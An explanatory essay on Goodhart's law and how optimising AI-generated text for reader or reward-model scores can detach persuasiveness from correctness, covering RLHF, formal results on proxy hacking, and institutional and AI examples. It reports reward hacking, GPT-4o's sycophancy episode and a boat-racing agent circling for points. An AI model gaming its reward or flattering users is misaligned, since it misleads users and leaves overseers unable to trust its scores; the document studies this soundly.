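# Goodhart's law and persuasive text: what happens when writing is optimised to convince

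## Goodhart's law and how written answers come to be scored

Goodhart's law is the observation that when people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it for. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary statistics in 1975, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, policing and machine learning. It applies to text whenever people select or reward writing for how good it seems to a reader. The companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, routinely do this when they adjust a model according to scores that readers, or stand-ins for readers, give its answers.

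In December 2024, some of the people who grade Gemini's answers for Google reportedly received new guidance. Raters had previously been allowed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024). The new guidance told them not to skip prompts that require specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that the field was not their own. The raters worked for an outsourcing firm, GlobalLogic, and truthfulness was among the things they assessed, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. A rater with no medical training, for example, could tell whether an answer about the dose of a heart drug was clear and addressed the question, but would have to grade it without knowing whether the dose was right.

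The *target* is what one wants from the system, which for that answer is the right dose for the patient. The grade is the *proxy*, which is measured in place of the target. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the target, such as using a confident tone or a tidy layout. Gaming need not be intentional, so a model that drifts towards confident wording because such wording scored well is gaming the grade. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly someone selects or trains the answers for high grades.

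Google replied to Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work. It also pointed out that raters comment on style and format, which need no expertise in the subject. If the ratings have no direct effect on the algorithms, the pressure on any single grade is weak. There is probably still some, since a company that measures its systems this way will presumably prefer the versions that score well.

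### Three wordings of the law

Goodhart's remark grew out of an equation that stopped working. He tells the story in an autobiographical essay, *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970 the Bank of England asked him to find out whether anyone could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping the direct controls on bank lending, in force more or less since 1939. If interest rates reliably moved the demand for money, officials could rely on interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation allowed, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

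Goodhart blames much of the failure on the change of rules itself, though critics blamed lax policy. The new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. The equation for narrow money still held. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

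He turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In its usual form, it holds that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that these regularities are genuine rather than chance correlations, but depend heavily on the institutions in place during the period the data come from.

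Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, formulated a similar law at about the same time, with some versions going back to 1969. Under Campbell's law, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Police under pressure could raise the rate but make justice worse by rewarding a captured burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, quite possibly including some he didn't commit.

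The wording that people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern was restating a line that Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability, had published a year earlier. Her example is the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects to get one.

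These are three different claims. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between quantities and doesn't require anyone to cheat, since the banks in his example were responding to new rules. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and it covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. Strathern's covers any measure and doesn't allow for degree, which makes it memorable but too strong, because a measure can lose part of its value and still be worth using. For written answers, a more modest claim is defensible, that a proxy tends to lose its link with the target once someone optimises it. How much of the link it loses, and how fast, has to be measured. Later writers have also split the law into several mechanisms. Campbell's point about damage to the activity raises a further worry, that written answers might get worse while their grades improve.

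### From predicted text to a scored answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). This stage, called pretraining, produces a program that continues text but isn't especially suited to answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

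The further training begins with examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later systems have built on. The team at OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers for a set of about 13,000 training prompts. The model then learned to predict those answers, just as it had earlier learned to predict web pages. At this stage no answers are scored, and the model learns to imitate the demonstrations, including any mistakes in them.

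Then comes the score. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors compared several of the model's answers and ranked them, and the team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The standard way to fit one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(\text{a reader prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

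If two answers have equal scores, the reader should be equally likely to pick either. If the first answer scores one point higher, the reader should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect $r$ only by affecting what readers choose.

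With the reward model in hand, the developers no longer need a person for each answer. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (some 31,000 in this case, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this update is the same as in ordinary training on examples, except that each answer counts in proportion to its reward. The whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Usually the quantity that training maximises includes a brake:

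$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the *KL divergence* measures how far $\pi$'s distribution of outputs has moved from $\pi_0$'s. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is a response to Goodhart's law. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which leaves the training prone to over-optimisation unless something restrains it.

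An easier way to use the same score is *best-of-n*, in which the developer draws *n* candidate answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. At *n* = 1 there is no optimisation pressure, and the pressure rises with *n*. In RLHF, the KL divergence similarly measures how far the optimisation has gone. In experiments, researchers can therefore increase the pressure by known amounts and observe the effect on the target.

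This three-step account simplifies current practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models. Lambert adds that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, and that it largely deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Where the score comes from, and whether it depends on being right

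Whether Goodhart's law bites on correctness depends a good deal on who or what produces the score.

Paid raters can catch an error if they know the subject or take the time to look things up, and this often helps. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on human approval also brought some improvement in truthfulness. But errors are easier to catch in the second kind of task, because a rater can compare the answer with the source. Only about 15% of the prompts in the comparison data were questions to answer, and close to half asked the model to generate some kind of text, where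 there may be no fact to get wrong.

Users also score answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge the reply, although they may find out later that the code didn't run. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to an update of GPT-4o, but soon withdrew the update for *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the signal as often useful but acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

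A reward model predicts how human raters would judge an answer. It inherits whatever the raters noticed or missed, and it can also predict their judgements wrongly. Developers now often use an existing reward model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, an existing open reward model generates every reward in the RLHF stage, with no new human judgements. The developers subtract a penalty for length, which is sensible because RLHF can make answers longer. They also track the reward on a separate set of prompts during training, which helps to show whether the gains carry over to new questions but not whether the answers are right.

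An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. It may have far more information about heart drugs than a contractor does, and fatigue doesn't affect its grading. It may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judge's biases. If the developer supplies a reference answer, the judge's task is close to checking. Without one, the judge is in the same position as the Gemini rater, though perhaps with more knowledge of the subject.

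Only an automatic check ties the reward to correctness by design. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares the last line of a calculation with a known result, and rewards the model accordingly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits such verified rewards with much of the success of recent reasoning models in mathematics and coding. It also notes that they make reward hacking, the usual name for gaming by a trained model, more visible. Tests can miss errors. A correct final number can also follow from faulty working, which is why some researchers train reward models to score the intermediate steps. Most questions people ask, such as those about a rash or a tenancy dispute, have no automatic test.

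Deployed systems mix these sources. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users as separate considerations in choosing its reward signals, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. So hardly any commercial model is trained purely to seem right. Models differ in how much of their total score they would keep if their answers became false but stayed just as appealing.

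### Correct, convincing, persuasive

OpenAI's list distinguishes between being right and being liked. Studies of text require a finer distinction because they measure three different properties, and their titles do not always make clear which.

An answer is *correct* if it agrees with the *ground truth*, an independent record of which answers are right. It is *convincing* to a reader or judge if they take it to be correct, so a flawed proof may convince a first-year student and no one else. Text is *persuasive* if it shifts what people say they believe. Researchers report the size of that shift as the text's *persuasive effect*, usually in percentage points against a control group that did not read it.

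Correctness, convincingness and persuasive effect can each occur without the others. A correct answer that tells readers what they already thought is convincing but has no persuasive effect. An essay that raises belief in a claim from 20% to 30% has a large persuasive effect, even though most of its readers still reject the claim. A policy question may have no ground truth, in which case correctness applies only to the factual claims in the answer. Liking is also separate, since a reader can press thumbs-up for a kind tone while doubting the content.

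Goodhart's law suggests that a language model scored on how convincing it is may become more convincing without becoming more correct. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and readers accept 70 of its answers. After training, readers accept 85, but the model still gets only 60 right. At least 10 of the accepted answers were wrong before training, and at least 25 are wrong after it. The readers would see only an improvement, because their scores would look the same if the model had learned more. To tell the two outcomes apart, an experimenter needs a ground truth that the readers cannot see, and must compare both acceptance and accuracy before and after training.

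The other part is that the system may become more convincing without understanding its subject. Counting errors can't establish this, because a pupil can recite a correct proof without following any of it, and a barrister who understands a case perfectly can still mislead the jury. Judging understanding requires separate evidence from what else the system can do, such as whether a model that explains a rule well can also apply it to a case its explanation didn't mention.

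## Why choosing by a proxy can leave the target behind

If readers have some ability to spot mistakes, an answer that convinces them is more likely to be right than one picked at random. Choosing answers by how convincing they are should therefore help at first. As optimisation pressure rises, correctness may keep improving, level off or fall. The *strong version of Goodhart's law* is the claim that it falls, because optimising a proxy effectively enough leaves the target worse off than not optimising the proxy at all. The familiar example in machine learning is overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more and more closely but eventually gets worse on new ones. The strong version doesn't always hold, and a few small models show what it depends on.

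### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, happens with any inexact measure, which the paper models as the goal plus random noise. An editor who picks the article that seems best researched will tend to get one that is well researched and also happens to read well, so it will usually be less well researched than it seems.

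In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the text into a range where the proxy's usual relationship to the target no longer holds. Suppose that among ordinary answers, those with three references are more reliable than those with none. Selecting hard for references may produce answers with sixty, and nobody has checked whether answers with that many are reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the proxy was only ever an approximation that worked in the familiar range from cases where the process that generates the data changes at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

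*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, writers who know more may write longer answers, so length correlates with quality. Picking the longest answer still favours knowledgeable writers, but telling everyone to write more doesn't make them better informed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a reward model learns to use length as a feature and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

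The fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires a second party with its own goals. If job applicants learn that a screening program looks for certain phrases, they will include them, whatever their experience. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law under this mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left it out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not apply to models that could.

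The mechanisms often occur together, as the last two arguably did when Goodhart's money-demand equation broke down.

### The best of a hundred drafts

The regressional case is easy to work out in numbers. Suppose an editor has 100 drafts of an answer. Each draft has a level of correctness $C$ and a level of polish $P$, which vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The reader's score is their sum:

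$$S = C + P.$$

The variances add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning draft scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on average. Correctness and polish vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's expected correctness is therefore about 1.77.

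Half of the winning draft's expected score comes from polish. An editor who could judge correctness directly would have picked a draft with an expected correctness of 2.51. Still, 1.77 is far better than the 0 expected of a random draft, and choosing from more drafts raises it further. With 10,000 drafts, the winner scores about 5.45 and has an expected correctness of about 2.72. The gap between score and correctness has grown, but correctness has risen too, so the strong version of the law is false here.

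*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here, the editor should halve every score before believing it. This corrects the editor's expectations but doesn't change which draft gets chosen.

The comfortable result depends on polish being independent of correctness. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Let $a$ be the variance of correctness, $b$ the variance of polish and $c$ the covariance between them, which is negative if more polished drafts tend to be less correct. For normal distributions, they show that the average correctness of drafts scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

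$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the editor's case. The proof assumes that correctness varies more than polish does, which guarantees that $a+c$ is positive. If polish varies more, $a+c$ can be negative. Suppose polish has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with correctness, perhaps because writers who don't know the answer make up for it with style. Then $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$. The score still has variance 2 and the best of 100 drafts still scores about 3.55, so the editor couldn't distinguish this case from the earlier one by the scores alone. But the expected correctness of the best-scoring draft is now −0.89, which is worse than a random draft's.

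Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, for normal distributions, the correlation between score and goal among the selected items shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. They call the outcome *benign* if the goal still keeps rising, *weak* if it never exceeds some level below its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum.

### When polish takes time away from checking

The editor's drafts already exist, but when a text has yet to be written, the score affects how the writer spends their time. The target can then fall even though the reader rewards correctness.

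Suppose a writer has 10 hours to divide between checking facts ($c$ hours from here on) and polishing ($p$ hours). The value of the piece is $\sqrt{c}$, so each extra hour of checking adds less than the one before. The reader notices some of the checking but mostly sees the polish, and gives a score of

$$0.25\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{p}, \qquad c + p = 10.$$

A conscientious writer who spends 8 hours checking produces a value of 2.83 and a score of 2.12. To maximise the score, the writer would move time from checking to polishing until an extra minute of either added the same amount to the score. This happens at $p = 16c$, or about 0.59 hours of checking and 9.41 of polishing. The score rises to 3.26, but the value falls to 0.77.

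Before anyone paid writers by the score, it could have looked like an excellent proxy. If a group of writers worked different total hours but all spent 80% of them checking, their scores would be exactly proportional to the value of their work, and a study would find a perfect correlation. That correlation would depend on a habit the writers had no reason to keep once they were paid by the score. To keep a score-maximising writer at 8 hours of checking, readers would have to give checking twice the weight of polish rather than a quarter of it.

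The damage also tends to come later than the gains. Cutting the checking from 8 hours to 2 achieves about 93% of the possible increase in score and halves the value. The last 7% of the increase accounts for nearly a third of the total loss in value. The starting point also matters, because a writer who began with half an hour of checking would do slightly more of it to raise the score.

Economists have studied this problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. Paying more for one task draws the worker's attention away from the rest, so the case for rewarding a task weakens as the tasks competing with it for time become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when one task can be measured well. Critics of paying teachers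 by their students' test results had made a similar argument, that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. In the writer's case, a fact-checker with separate hours and a fixed wage would do the checking, so time spent on polish would no longer reduce the time for checking.

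In the writer's case the score includes correctness but gives it too little weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that omits part of the target altogether. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. Limited space and attention force a trade-off, which they model by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. The best split for the proxy gives about 7.07 to each of the first two and nothing to the others, which raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total from 20 to 14.1.

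They then prove a much harsher general result. Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. One condition is that at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough to do that much damage. The other is, roughly, that changing the world very far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Returns that diminish to zero are enough to satisfy the second condition if the quantities contribute separately to value and to resource use, and increasing each one always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The result is less alarming for a single answer, because a neglected quality such as accuracy can fall no lower than zero.

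### How hard the selection has been

The KL divergence, the penalty term in the formula for RLHF, makes it possible to compare these cases with a trained model. If $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability after training, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that were once rare. Its unit is the *nat* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If training raises the frequency of one answer from 1% to 50%, and the other answers keep their relative proportions, the divergence is about 1.6 nats.

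For best-of-*n*, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model might give by their score, and let $u$ be the fraction of them that a given answer beats. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. Putting that density into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

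This formula is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper limit if some do. It gives about 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100, and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. So even choosing the best of a very large number of answers moves the distribution only a modest distance.

The formula doesn't depend on what the score measures. An editor who picks the most correct of 100 drafts and one who picks the longest both move 3.6 nats from the original distribution of drafts. The KL divergence measures selection pressure, and the harm that pressure does depends on the errors in the score.

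### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely as a safeguard when the reward is true utility plus a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve.

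A model can raise its average score with little KL divergence by occasionally giving an absurdly high-scoring answer. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training makes them occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If training instead makes scores above a million occur once in 100,000 answers, the average still rises by at least about 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

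In the heavy-tailed case, the model gives its ordinary answers nearly all the time, so its average utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use *catastrophic Goodhart* to mean an arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the starting model had. The theorem needs the reward to be heavy-tailed under the starting model, with a finite mean, and the true utility to be light-tailed, but it doesn't need the error to be independent of the utility. It only proves that such models exist. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also raise utility. They are more pessimistic about fixing the divergence at a set level, which they expect would leave utility near its starting value.

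Selecting every answer that scores above a threshold can also fail, if the score is the answer's utility plus some error. When the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is almost certainly the result of a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the stronger conclusion that score and utility correlate negatively among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the utility's.

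If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty makes utility grow without bound. The editor's 100 drafts are a case of this kind. But the result depends on independence. In one counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and answers of middling utility get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, while very good and very bad answers get no error. All the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so strong selection keeps picking middling answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors go with poor answers. The true goal's value then falls towards zero as selection gets stronger, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter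 tail, the opposite of what the earlier theorems might suggest.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for 16,000 passages written by a chat model, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. These reward models probably weren't vulnerable to the catastrophic trick, although they were small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

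Dependence between error and utility is therefore the more plausible danger for text. Kwa and colleagues think it explains why experiments with reward models have still found that true quality falls under strong optimisation.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy that stayed safe however hard anyone optimised it would avoid the whole problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy's average while lowering the average of the true reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing outputs, possibly at random, as a language model does.

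Some simple proxies are unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom loses some information, but it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher score than a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

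Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose at random, with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same average, which makes it useless, and the other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Ranking the individual answers correctly is not enough. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a reader scores them 0, 2 and 3, which puts them in the right order. A model that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 2 and an average value of 1. A model that tosses a coin between the worst and best answers has an average score of 1.5 and an average value of 1.5. Switching from the coin toss to the middle answer therefore raises the score but lowers the value, so the reader's score is a hackable proxy.

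To rule this out, the proxy has to get the sizes of the differences right as well as the order. Averages are linear in the probabilities, so any mismatch in the differences leaves some mixtures of answers that the proxy and the target rank in opposite orders. It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. But Skalse and colleagues find that for any finite list of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

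They describe their definition as "strict, arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the harmful change. A proxy can also count as hackable because it gives a low score to a policy with a high true reward, however outlandish that policy is. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a proxy's failure to reward that does little harm. A hackable proxy has no guarantee that raising its score won't lower the true reward, but it may work perfectly well in practice.

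*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that is closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if optimising it fully leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the test of Skalse and colleagues.

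A proxy can fail this test even when it correlates highly with the target. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true acceptability (the chance that the output is acceptable) and 40% a spurious feature.

| Output | Probability before training | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
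|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output might be a confident answer with invented references. It is the worst of the three but has a slightly higher reward than the others. Because this output is rare before training, the reward still correlates with acceptability at about 0.88 and looks like a good proxy. RLHF with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Gans works out the two ends of the process, and the same formula gives the stages in between.

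| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second output with the first, and acceptability improves a good deal. Once the second output has almost gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing the first with the third. The reward then rises by about 0.02 while acceptability falls by more than half. This decline doesn't require a heavy tail or an enormous error, since every reward lies between 0.48 and 0.64.

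### When optimising a proxy is harmless

A proxy is safest when it ranks the outputs correctly. Best-of-*n* then always picks the best candidate, even if the scores are on the wrong scale. RLHF with a KL penalty is also safe if training reaches the optimum. Gans proves that when the reward equals true acceptability, the trained model does at least as well as the original on any objective that rises with acceptability. The same argument works for any reward that rises with acceptability, because the optimum shifts probability from worse outputs to better ones. This covers the reader who scored three answers 0, 2 and 3. That proxy is hackable, but training from the original model to the optimum doesn't make the harmful change.

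Even if the order is sometimes wrong, optimisation can be harmless when the errors are light-tailed and independent of correctness. It wastes some effort, as the editor did, but the target keeps improving. A handwritten exam might come close to this, if neat handwriting is no more common among students who know less. That independence is doubtful for written answers in general, because a writer who is unsure of the facts can still choose a confident tone, and may have more reason to.

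When the problem is competition for effort, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy is safe if the optimiser leaves unchanged everything the proxy omits and the proxy values the remaining quantities correctly. A model told to improve an answer's style without altering any factual claim would meet the first condition, if it obeyed. They also prove that an incomplete proxy can bring real gains if the changes are small and people choose the proxy again after each one. The proxy has to include the quantities people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require, and the optimiser must not waste resources.

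Otherwise, safety depends on stopping in time. In Gans's example, a penalty of 0.035 gives a much better model than no training, but a penalty of 0.005 gives one that is worse than no training. The average reward rises at every step, so it can't show where to stop. Someone has to find that point by checking a sample of the answers against the ground truth as the pressure increases.

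## How often metrics are gamed in institutions, simulated agents and coding agents

Mathematics shows that optimising a proxy score can worsen the target it stands for, but not how often this happens in practice. Finding out requires measuring the score and the target separately. Economists and health researchers have done this in a few institutions. AI researchers can do it more easily because they can run the same task hundreds of times and inspect every step.

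### Test scores in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago's school system could put a school on probation if too few of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and pupils in certain grades needed a minimum score to move up a grade. Some teachers altered their pupils' answer sheets, and *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated how many did so.

Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to each question, for grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and slumped the next. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of them, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Good teaching can also make scores jump, but pupils who have learned more should keep most of the gain, and they have no reason to make identical mistakes. The two signs should be more or less unrelated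 in honest classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms showed both than chance would predict. They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses teachers who change a few answers here and there. The rate also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which links the cheating to the use of scores as a target.

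*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes a 2002 test of its method for detecting cheating. School system officials retested more than a hundred classrooms a few weeks after the real exam and kept the teachers away from the answer sheets. Scores fell steeply in the classrooms that the method had flagged, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

Test scores could overstate how much pupils had learned even where nobody altered an answer sheet. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the exam that carried the penalties rose sharply after 1996, while scores on a lower-stakes state exam showed no comparable gain. He attributes the rise largely to exam-specific skills and greater pupil effort. Schools also placed more children in special education and shifted attention away from science and social studies. These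 responses are closer to those of Goodhart's bankers, who broke no rules, than to those of Campbell's police.

### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the British government rated each hospital trust in England from zero to three stars every year. The rating depended heavily on waiting-time targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the second quarter of 2004.

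Bevan and Hood also compared the hospitals' own figures with a survey of patients. The hospitals reported that 96% of patients were out within four hours, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but it would take a lot of error to produce a 19-point gap. There were also reports of hospitals keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, and of managers bringing in extra staff for the week when officials measured performance.

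The ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. At some services, the number of recorded responses spiked just before eight minutes and dropped suddenly after, where honest response times should have formed a smooth curve. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. The services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

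Managers can game a target and still improve the service, in which case the score exaggerates a real gain. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same regime of ratings and sanctions. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, and the study found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients were in worse health when they left. Waits in emergency departments may also have improved, even though the 77% in Bevan and Hood's survey is well short of 96%.

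### What the boat's score left out

A simulated agent, such as a program that learns to play a video game, can game a score even though it has no career to protect or colleagues to deceive. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers trained the agent to maximise points.

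The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

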